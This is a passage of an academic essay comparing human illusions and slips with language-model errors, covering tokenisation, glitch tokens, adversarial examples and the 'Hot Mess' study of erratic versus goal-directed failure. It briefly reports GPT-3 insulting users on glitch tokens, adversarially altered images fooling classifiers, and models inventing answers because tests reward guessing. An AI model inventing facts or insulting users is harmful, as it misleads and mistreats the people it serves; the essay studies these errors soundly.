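The errors with altered pictures and famous riddles plausibly come from learned expectations that usually help. Other errors are caused by how a system is built. The blind spot in human vision is an example. The optic nerve leaves the eye through the retina, and the exit point has no light-sensitive cells, so each eye misses a small patch of the view.

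People rarely notice their blind spots, because each eye's blind spot covers a different part of the scene and the brain fills in the gap from its surroundings. If a viewer closes one eye and a small object falls in the other eye's blind spot, he sees plain background there. Filling in is a sensible guess, since most patches of a scene resemble their surroundings, but good eyesight doesn't require the gap itself. Octopuses don't have one, because their nerve fibres leave from behind the light-sensitive cells.

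McCoy and colleagues attribute the blind spot to the eye's "architecture". They contrast it with our taste for fatty food, which became harmful when our surroundings changed, and with back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. They expect language models to have quirks from the same three sources, which in a model are the network's design, the training text and the training task.

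### A motion illusion without an agreed cause

In the Rotating Snakes illusion, a still picture of coiled, brightly coloured rings seems to turn, mostly at the edge of vision. No explanation is generally accepted, according to *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* (Cheng, Rosario and colleagues, 2026). One proposal is that cells in the visual cortex respond sooner to some levels of contrast than to others. Signals from neighbouring bands of the picture would then arrive one after another, as they do when something moves. Another is that early vision makes biased estimates of local motion. The illusion would be a quirk of timing under the first proposal, but under the second it might be a by-product of something useful, if the bias generally helps.

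Cheng and colleagues gave the Rotating Snakes picture to ten programs that estimate motion, and simulated several ways of looking at it. The program that best matched human perception, though only partially, was modelled on biological vision. It responded most strongly to shifts like those caused by the eye's tiny involuntary movements. The researchers disabled parts of this program and found that, to reproduce the illusion, it needed to detect more complex features of motion as well as simple ones, and needed feedback loops to combine local signals into a rotating whole. These results, from a conference poster, suggest mechanisms to look for in people but don't show that people have them. Until someone finds the cause of the illusion, it can't support the claim that human errors come from processes that mostly work.

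### How tokenisation hides letters

Language models have something like a blind spot for spelling, because a program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number before the model processes it. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words need several. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which takes four tokens in one model and nine in some others.

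Suppose a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers, and the third does not show that "berry" contains two *r*'s. Many people therefore blame tokenisation when a chatbot miscounts the *r*'s in "strawberry".

However, models can learn how tokens are spelled. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made almost no mistakes on McCoy and colleagues' spelling test, although every word in it was a single token. The input didn't show the words' letters, so the models must have learned the spellings in training.

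*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) adds that a model could in principle count letters exactly. The number of *r*'s in a word is the sum of the *r*'s in its tokens, which for "strawberry" is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the count for each token and add up the counts for any word. Tokenisation doesn't destroy the information, but McCoy and colleagues suspect it makes the letters harder to use. Most people can spell "Mississippi", but counting its *s*'s without writing it down takes some effort.

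### Whether tokenisation explains the miscounting

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first. GPT-4o did best. The table gives its accuracy on three tasks and the correlation between its success and four features of the question. A negative correlation means it did worse as the feature increased.

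| Task | Accuracy | Number of tokens | Word length | Correct answer | Length of the token containing the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 89% | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.34 | not applicable |
| Find its first position | 65% | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Find its last position | 63% | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.26 |

The number of tokens made almost no difference. GPT-4o miscounted mainly when the letter occurred several times. It had more trouble finding a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token, as we would expect if tokens obscure the order of their letters. All these correlations are fairly weak, so most of the variation has some other source.

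The study compares words with one another, and all seven models it tested used byte-pair encoding. If tokenisation makes the letters in every word equally hard to count, this comparison won't reveal the effect. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on tokens and one on single characters.

Uzan and Pinter also found that the models' errors overlapped very little in counting but substantially in finding the last position, which might suggest that the last-position errors have a common cause. But some of the difference follows from the error rates, which averaged 23 percent for counting and 68 percent for the last position. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, two models with those error rates and unrelated errors would both get about 13 percent wrong in counting and about 51 percent wrong in finding the last position.

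*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that tokenisation explains miscounting. Every model tested counted the items in a list more accurately when they were random strings, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. This may be because random strings are easier to tell apart. When one model had to count eleven items that each contained several words, 85 percent of its answers were "12".

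*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families counted letters little better than chance, but failed in different ways. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", which resembles giving the canonical answer, since a letter that appears in a word usually appears only once. The Llama models gave each possible answer about equally often, which looks more like random guessing.

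Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, examined the internal activity of five small models as they failed to count how often a word was repeated in a list. A simple statistical method could recover the correct count from this activity almost perfectly at every layer after the input. But one block of processing, 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network, overwrote the count with a fixed wrong answer. Disabling the block changed the wrong answer, so the block was at least part of the cause. Tokenisation accounted for none of the failure.

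Tokenisation has a clearer effect on arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined addition errors in which a model lines up the digits of two numbers wrongly. GPT-5 made fewer of these errors when the number of digits was divisible by three. The error rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle, and all three models appear to use tokens of up to three digits. A six-digit number fills two such tokens exactly, while a seven-digit number leaves one digit over. Models that give every digit its own token did not show this pattern, but they tended to make more alignment errors overall.

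Tokenisation is therefore a reasonable explanation for some errors in addition and in locating letters, but a doubtful one for miscounting. These studies don't establish how often the leading models of 2026 miscount letters, because the letter-counting tests used small or older models. A model can avoid much of the difficulty of counting letters by spelling the word out or running a short program.

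### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that certain strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, made GPT-3 models behave strangely. When asked to repeat one of these strings, a model might say a different word, evade the request or insult the user. One reader who tried to reproduce the results saw wrong words but no insults.

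Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. The most active members had posted so often that their usernames became tokens. The developers then apparently left most of these posts out of the model's training text, so the model had almost never encountered those tokens, and its internal representations of them were more or less random. One commenter compared this to having an extra eye that faces the inside of your skull and sends no signal until a researcher shines a light on it.

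Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They looked for tokens that a model would hardly ever produce, even when the prompt asked it to repeat them. Among roughly a thousand candidates, they confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same text. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokeniser but was trained on different text. Similarly, GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser, had 200 such tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in two versions of GPT-2.

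Closely related models do not always share the same glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found 1,070 glitch tokens common to the Llama 2 models it compared, an overlap of only about a third. But Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 and 32 under-trained tokens in the two Llama 2 models they tested, so the two studies were evidently counting different things.

Some glitches may have been less arbitrary than others. ChatGPT sometimes read the usernames as numbers, and a commenter suggested that it had learned this from text where the names appeared among numbers. If so, reading them as numbers was a reasonable inference from very little evidence. Nobody has offered a similar explanation for the insults.

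OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT within ten days of the first report, and a later reviewer of the post believed it had mostly or entirely disappeared from current versions. But Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every open model they tested in 2024, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. Researchers were still working on repairs in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* proposed splitting the affected text into different tokens without retraining the model.

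### Signal, noise and artefact

It can be hard to tell whether a strange answer comes from a fault in the system or from something real that people can't perceive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses this problem for networks that classify pictures. In a famous case, researchers altered a picture of a panda in a way that people could not see, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Inputs altered like this are called adversarial examples.

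Researchers first assumed that the networks had learned noise, meaning accidental details of their training pictures. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 that challenged this assumption. Networks trained only on adversarial pictures classified ordinary new pictures well. The team also removed from the training pictures the features that people can't recognise. Networks trained on these altered pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary ones. We would expect this if the errors are adaptive by-products of a strategy that also supports normal performance.

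Buckner argues that a feature can help a network predict the right label without being a real property of the object. It may be an artefact, which the method of processing adds. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good clue to where the light is coming from, but its shape depends partly on the lens. Buckner's own example is a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. Sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him one when he cycled through a forest in Germany. During his time there, the aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

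Other features may be real even though people can't perceive them. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so they may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Buckner suggests that networks that predict how proteins fold may also rely on real patterns too complex for people to grasp. If so, a network's answer could be based on a real pattern even if it seems bizarre to us.

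Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on its purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares. The flares would be artefacts only for a viewer who mistook them for part of the scene, such as a weapon firing.

Buckner therefore wants a theory of artefacts for neural networks that would classify the odd features and identify which design choices produce each kind. Researchers could then analyse the same data with differently built networks, since a feature that all of them detect is less likely to be an artefact. They could also check whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world, which should not happen if it is an artefact.

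Comparing differently built systems has already helped explain the addition errors. The three-digit pattern appears in models with three-digit tokens and not in models with single-digit tokens, so it very likely comes from the tokeniser. But agreement between models is informative only if they differ in the relevant part. As Buckner says, we can't know which parts to vary until we know which ones produce which features.

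### Does a good reason for the design excuse the error?

Developers have a good reason to use tokens. Land and Bartolo report that models which take in raw bytes usually run considerably slower, since the same text becomes a longer sequence. A faster model can learn from more text for the same money, which should make it more accurate in general. McCoy and colleagues describe their approach as close to resource rationality, the idea that we should judge thinking by how well it uses limited resources. By that standard, some trouble with letters may be a reasonable trade-off for efficiency. The efficient-coding explanation of the waterfall illusion is similarly based on limited resources.

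On the other hand, an adaptive by-product has to come from a strategy that works for the system itself, and the reason for using tokens is the developers'. Someone who bets that a coiled shape is not a snake is usually right, and his occasional errors are on that same question. Tokenisation, by contrast, makes questions about letters harder and improves something else. If any saving were enough to make an error an adaptive by-product, a factory's misprinted rulers would qualify because the factory saves money by not checking them.

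An error may be an accident or a by-product of a useful design choice, and one way to tell is to ask what would get worse if developers removed its cause. Glitch tokens are accidental errors. Removing their cause doesn't seem to make the model perform any worse, and Land and Bartolo point out that these tokens waste space in the vocabulary. Developers can largely prevent them by building the tokeniser from the model's own training text. Trouble with letter positions is a better candidate for a by-product, because Uzan and Pinter found that longer tokens, which make processing more efficient, also obscure where the letters are. Addition errors are the strongest candidate, since three-digit tokens may reduce digit-alignment errors overall while causing some when numbers have certain lengths. But that evidence comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways.

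A defender of the argument from human precedent could also compare tokenisation to short sight. A model might reason well from input that obscures the letters, just as a short-sighted person can reason well from a blurred image. This defence works only when the input causes the error. In the small models that Venkatesh studied, the correct count was already present inside the network, but later processing replaced it with a wrong one.

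## How often model errors repeat and are shared

Some model errors vary between attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for one birthday. Other errors should recur, such as the fixed wrong count in the small models that Venkatesh studied. The difference matters because inconsistent answers are one reason to doubt that models have beliefs. Researchers have measured how much of a model's error repeats across attempts and how often different models make the same error.

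### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose we ask a model the same question many times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we measure error as the squared distance between the score and 1, the average error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average score and 1. The variance is the average squared distance between its individual scores and that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions in a test:

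error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Two hypothetical models answer the same ten questions many times, and each is wrong on 40 percent of its attempts. Model A always fails the same four questions. Model B fails different questions each time, with a 40 percent chance of error on every question. Its average score on each question is 0.6, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, and the remaining 0.24 of its 0.4 error is variance.

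| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |

If we sampled many answers to each question and kept the most common one, Model B would get nearly every question right, but Model A would still get the same four wrong.

Forty percent of Model B's error counts as bias, even though there is no question that it tends to fail, because its average score still falls short of 1. With this scoring, a question that a model gets wrong with probability p has an error-incoherence of 1 − p. In another version of the decomposition, which uses the model's most common answer instead of its average, all of Model B's error would count as variance. Hägele and colleagues use a third version for their main results, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to each option. They found similar trends with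 all three.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On the science and general knowledge questions, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effects of both the examples and random sampling.

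Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions also had higher error-incoherence.

Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a model may reason for longer when it is unsure which of several plausible answers is right. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

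Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions in every difficulty group. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

Under the simple scoring, a model whose errors are spread evenly over the questions has an error-incoherence of 1 − p, which rises as it makes fewer errors. On easy questions, error-incoherence instead fell in the larger models, so their remaining errors were probably concentrated on a few questions that they nearly always failed. Some of those questions may have had the wrong answer in the key, in which case a model that always answered correctly would appear to make a perfectly consistent error. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the key had no such mistakes.

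In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Mistakes in an answer key can't explain this result, because the researchers knew exactly where the lowest point was.

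In all these tests, bias means distance from the correct answer, whatever the cause. A model has a large bias if it gives the usual number of legs for every altered animal, or if it learned a false date from a misprint. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because that objective differs from what the developers wanted. They thought the objectives were sound in their own tests, but they didn't measure the two sources of bias separately.

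### Criticism of the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that this definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the researchers conflate it with the ordinary meaning of the word. In ordinary English, an incoherent person contradicts himself or has no stable aims. Error-incoherence describes only the make-up of a model's errors, not how often they occur. If a model gets each question wrong once in a hundred attempts, its error-incoherence is 99 percent by the simple scoring, but most people would call it very consistent.

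One critic made a similar point with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001, and asked whether its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. That may be a good reason to collect the measurements, but it doesn't address the objection to the word "incoherence". High error-incoherence is not evidence that a model is too erratic to have beliefs.

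*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion, and focuses on how questions were grouped by reasoning length. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as one thing, because failures with different causes and remedies can all add to the variance. The set-up partly supports this objection, since it counts changes in an answer as variance whether they come from the worked examples or the random draw, although only the latter is random in the usual sense.

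### The rewording test

Potash varied only the wording of a question, and compared a model's direct estimate of a probability with the figure that follows from its other answers. For example, three wordings of one question might give gaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 between the two figures, and three wordings of another might give 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. The average size of the gap is 0.4 in both cases, but the gaps for the first question are all positive, while those for the second cancel out.

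An average of three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance, σ², so Potash subtracts it:

(persistent gap)² = (average gap)² − σ²/3

For the first question, σ² is 0.01 and the persistent gap is about 0.40. For the second, the result is negative, so he counts it as zero. In the study, he averages over many questions before taking the square root, because three answers give little information about any one question.

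| Model | Persistent gap, in log-odds (95% interval) | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
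| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

Four of the seven models have a persistent gap clearly above zero, although GPT-6.1 Sol's is small. DeepSeek V4-Pro's two figures match almost exactly on most questions and are consistently far apart on a few. In every model, larger gaps go with larger errors against the true probability. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

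Potash compared different wordings of the same question and found that longer reasoning was not associated with larger gaps. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because he related reasoning length to the size of the gap, not to the variance. But it is a reason to doubt that long reasoning makes every kind of judgement less consistent.

Some errors also recur when the prompts differ much more. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students wrote their own prompts and had OpenAI models answer each question 50 times. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question (typically two or three students), meaning that at least 80 percent of its attempts gave the same wrong answer. Its confident errors were often more scattered on a mathematics competition where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The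 same wrong answer is more likely to recur on a four-option test like GPQA, because each question has only three wrong answers.

### When different models choose the same wrong answer

An error that recurs in one model may not occur in others. Kim and colleagues measured how often models share errors on two leaderboards. The smaller one, with 71 models, produced the 60 percent figure described earlier. The larger one has 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both answered a question wrong there, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

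More accurate models tended to agree more on both leaderboards. On the smaller one, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer, but on the larger one it mattered less than having the same developer or basic design.

Shared errors can also go unnoticed when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

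Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. They concluded that the errors are shared misconceptions, not noise. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

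The 87 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share chance would produce. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would produce more than a third. For example, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, making the share 100 percent, and disagree the rest of the time, making it 50 percent, for an average of 67 percent. If only one model failed a question, the share would always be 100 percent.

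A stronger test is to predict the wrong answer in advance. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand implied meanings in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Punjabi example, a parent says she will bathe in the Ganges once her daughter is married, which expresses relief at having fulfilled a duty. All five models took it as a travel plan. The test deliberately included literal readings among the wrong options. Where one was clearly identifiable, models that answered wrongly chose it 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. These errors are systematic as well as shared, because the kind of wrong answer was predictable.

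### Seeds, prompts and a liking for the letter A

Some apparent patterns come from the way researchers run a test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) reasoned that a model that doesn't know some fact should tend to fail every question that depends on it. Ali therefore looked for groups of questions that models answered correctly or incorrectly together more often than chance or a model's general skill would explain.

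He first ran the same questions through one model many times. When each answer had its own random seed, he detected no such groups in any of twelve sets of runs. The groups appeared when every question in a run shared a seed, because the sampling program then used the same random numbers for each question, and a draw that favoured "B" on one favoured it on all. Shared worked examples also produced groups, in one case because the model copied the answer letters from the examples.

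Ali then compared 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. Apart from general skill, the main pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose correct answer was "A".

To test whether the pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters or from gaps in knowledge, he moved the options so that each correct answer appeared once under every letter. Gaps in knowledge should have tied the pattern to particular questions, but it followed the letter. When he counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, just a marginal pattern remained, and he traced it mainly to two pairs of nearly identical models.

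These results don't refute Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether an answer was right, not which wrong option a model chose. His test can also miss patterns that only a few models share. But letter preferences could make models agree on wrong options too, since two models that favour "A" when guessing will often make the same wrong guess.

A model's bias toward certain answer letters also affects how repeatable its errors seem. Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 GPQA questions and asked each version 50 times. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every version for only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35 percent. Both models chose "D" much less than a quarter of the time, whichever answer it labeled.

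In a small exploratory comparison, Ding allowed for letter preferences when measuring agreement between models from different developers. On the 15 of 46 questions that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed, they chose the same wrong option ten times. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on ten of the 14 questions they both failed. Letter preferences alone would have produced agreement on 31 and 38 percent of these questions, respectively. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on six out of 12, which was not clearly above chance. The numbers are tiny, but letter preferences don't seem to explain the agreement with the two smaller Claude models.

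### Flawed answer keys and common training data

Models can also agree because the answer key is wrong. In Ding's comparison, all four models chose D on a question whose official answer was B, which may mean that they share a misconception or that they are all right.

A few wrong answers in a test's key can greatly inflate how often accurate models appear to make the same errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of them with the wrong answer in the key, and that models otherwise make unrelated errors. Two models that each know 97 percent of the answers will rarely make a real mistake on the same question, but both will give the true answer to nearly all of the 20 flawed questions and be marked wrong. They will therefore appear to agree on about 93 percent of their joint errors. Two models that each know 60 percent of the answers will appear to agree on about 35 percent,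 because their real errors outnumber the flawed questions.

Wrong answer keys could therefore explain some of the finding that accurate models share more errors. They are less likely to explain the high average agreement, since weaker models fail far more questions than are likely to have a wrong key. Experts could measure the effect by rechecking the questions that many models fail in the same way. When Manrique and colleagues inspected their ten hardest questions, they found one with an inconsistent option ("thirty percent (10%)"), two that depended on a document the models hadn't received, and one about a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Models also tended to miss answers such as "both" or "none of the above", which looks more like a real shared error.

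Models may also share errors because they share training data. Two models trained on the same web page could both repeat its mistakes. Shared data can also teach models a useful pattern, such as that beetles have six legs, which then leads them all to miscount the legs of an unusual beetle. Ali did not test why his near-duplicate models failed together. To separate these causes, researchers could train models on texts that don't overlap. A copied mistake should disappear in a model that wasn't trained on its source, while an error that comes from a widespread regularity should remain.

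Models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Giving the same questions to people would help test this. If people who get a question wrong choose the same option as the models, the agreement is evidence about the question as well as about the models.

### Noisy by-products and consistent faults

These studies show that some model errors are repeatable, even across prompts written by different people, and that many are shared by models from different developers. They don't show how much agreement would remain after removing the effects of incorrect answer keys and models' preferences for certain answer letters. We also can't tell from either property whether an error is an adaptive by-product.

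Variance and bias don't reliably show whether an error is arbitrary or a by-product of something useful. If a driver who means to buy fish goes home by mistake one time in ten, his error-incoherence (the share of his error due to variance) is 90 percent, even though the habit behind the mistake is useful. The misprinted ruler's error is all bias, even though the misprint is arbitrary.

High variance may even strengthen the argument from human precedent, since an error is a slip only if the model is able to do the task correctly. Model B gets each question right more than half the time, which is evidence of that ability unless guessing would do as well. Model A always gets its four questions wrong, so its answers provide no such evidence.

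The literal readings in Singh and colleagues' test are the shared errors that are most plausibly by-products of a useful strategy, since most sentences are meant roughly literally. People who failed the original riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' study often took the words literally too. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model to look for implied meanings and then giving it both indirect and plain sentences. If literal reading is a useful strategy, the trained model should make fewer mistakes on indirect sentences, such as the one about the Ganges, and more on plain sentences about people who really are planning a trip.

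## Whether the two explanations are of the same kind

A model that takes a remark about the Ganges literally and a viewer who sees a faint pattern as slow may both be following habits that usually work. According to the fourth premise of the argument from human precedent, processes that mostly work explain model errors in the same way they explain human errors. The resemblance alone does not establish this, so we have to compare the explanations as well as the errors.

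### A shared method

The Bayesian account of illusions and the account of model errors have a common origin. McCoy and colleagues say they took their approach from cognitive science, crediting David Marr, Roger Shepard and John Anderson. One of them, Thomas Griffiths, had earlier defended Bayesian psychology against the charge that its explanations were just-so stories.

Marr, who studied vision, proposed three levels at which we can explain any system that processes information, and Ku and colleagues describe them. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the steps by which the system approximates that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. For a flying bird, the laws of lift and drag belong to the computational level, and its pattern of flapping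 or soaring belongs to the algorithmic level.

Both accounts of error belong to the computational level, so they could be of the same kind even if brains and neural networks work very differently. Anderson specified what such an account has to describe: the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues the goal, and the limits on its computation. In a language model, these are the training task, the training text and the design of the network. The two accounts then match quite closely:

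| | A faint moving pattern | A message in a cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Work out the speed from the image | Work out the text that should come next |
| Relevant statistics | How fast things usually move | How common each sentence is |
| Weakness in the evidence | Noisy measurements | Inexact knowledge of the cipher |
| Predicted error | The pattern looks too slow | A commoner sentence replaces the right one |
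| What should reduce the error | More contrast | More practice with the cipher |

In both cases, Bayes' rule leads from the first three rows to the last two.

Researchers have also tested models directly with methods developed for people. Ku and colleagues report that Griffiths and others worked out GPT-4's assumptions about how long things last, using the model of everyday predictions that Griffiths and Tenenbaum had tested on people. In another study, researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events. The probabilities of rain and no rain, for example, must add up to 1, and some more complicated sums must equal zero. GPT-4's answers broke these rules in a regular pattern that resembled people's.

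When the researchers repeated their questions, the answers varied most for events of middling probability, again as people's do. This last similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because answers near 0 or 100 percent have less room to vary.

People are also more likely to accept an argument as valid if its conclusion is believable, and so are language models. Many people would accept "All dogs are animals, some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets", although the conclusion doesn't follow. But the models learned from text written by people who make this mistake. A model could have copied the mistake without having anything like the process that produces it in people.

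McCoy and colleagues don't expect a system's goal to explain everything about it, and they acknowledge that goal-based explanations have sometimes misled biologists and psychologists. There are also four reasons to doubt that the two explanations are as similar as they appear in the table.

### Priors about the world and priors about text

A visual prior describes the world, such as how fast objects move or how far away surfaces tend to be, whereas a language model's prior describes text. People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. For example, newspapers report far more plane crashes than safe landings.

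GPT-4's trouble with counting illustrates the difference. Suppose a model can't tell whether a list contains 29 or 30 letters, and "30" is five times as common in text as "29". If the model relies on how common the numbers are in text, it will give 30 a probability of 5/6. But if lists of 29 and 30 letters are equally common, the probability should be 1/2, so a prior that is accurate for numerals in text misleads the model about lists.

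Ku and colleagues offer a reply by pointing out that predicting text well requires implicit inferences about the events the text describes. Someone guessing the next word in a story about ice in a hot pan will do better if they know what heat does to ice. Text also often matches the world. Most writing about beetles gives them six legs, which is how many nearly all beetles have.

In the cipher task, a prior about text is the right kind to use, because the unknown is a sentence. If the messages came from ordinary correspondents, anyone who couldn't quite make out the last letter would do better to guess "own" than "owl".

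Human slips provide another reply. A driver who means to go to the fish store but turns for home is relying on how often he has taken each route, which reflects his own habits, not where fish is sold. If we excuse his error, we can't object to a model's error just because the prior behind it isn't about the outside world.

The objection still applies wherever text is a poor guide to the facts, as with the two numerals or a popular misconception. Dennett expects natural selection to give creatures mostly true beliefs about what matters to them. Training on text, by contrast, gives a model mostly true answers only to the extent that the text is true and represents the question fairly.

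### What counts as failure for a predictor

When a viewer misjudges the length of a line, his vision has failed at one of its functions. A language model might predict text perfectly and fail only to do what its user wanted. If so, we would be explaining a mismatch between what the model does and what it is used for, whereas an illusion is a failure of vision at its own task.

Philosophers of biology disagree about what gives a system a standard of its own. Ruth Millikan argues that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Robert Cummins argues that a part's function is its contribution to whatever ability we are trying to explain. On his theory, answering questions is as good a candidate for a language model's function as predicting text, and there is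 no fact about which standard belongs to the model itself. The objection therefore depends on something like Millikan's theory. Training resembles selection, since it keeps the changes to a network that improve its predictions.

However, GPT-4's decoding of "owl" as "own" was a bad prediction as well as a wrong answer. Web pages that give a coded message and its solution nearly always give the right solution, so an ideal predictor would decode the message correctly.

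A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can predict text as well as possible and still mislead the user by making up a wrong date. Similarly, a model that repeats a popular misconception may be accurately predicting what people write.

One reply is that selection continues after pretraining. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that a trait's function depends on why selection has maintained it recently, so functions can change. Developers now train models extensively on tasks that reward correct answers. On his account, accuracy would then be part of a model's function, and inventing a birthday would be a failure to perform that function. But this depends on what developers reward. Kalai and colleagues found that most tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance, and if training does the same, it selects for guessing.

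It is also doubtful that vision's own standard is truth. Purves and colleagues hold that natural selection shaped vision to produce useful behaviour. Stich argues more generally, against Dennett, that natural selection favours whatever beliefs help an animal, including false ones. An animal that falls ill after one meal might come to believe that all similar foods are poisonous. It would be wrong about most of them, but if there is plenty of other food, it loses little by avoiding them and may escape a fatal meal.

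If Stich is right, some human errors are also successes by the standard of the process that produced them. Whether an error is a failure by that standard therefore doesn't distinguish people from models, though it does distinguish the cipher errors, which are failures by any standard, from the invented birthdays.

### Uncertainty about a question with one answer

Even a perfect reasoner would have to guess whether a light on a dark night is a small lamp nearby or a large one far away, but it would find the only solution to a coded message. One could therefore object that the model is uncertain about the message only because it is incompetent, and that calling its answer a best guess is too generous.

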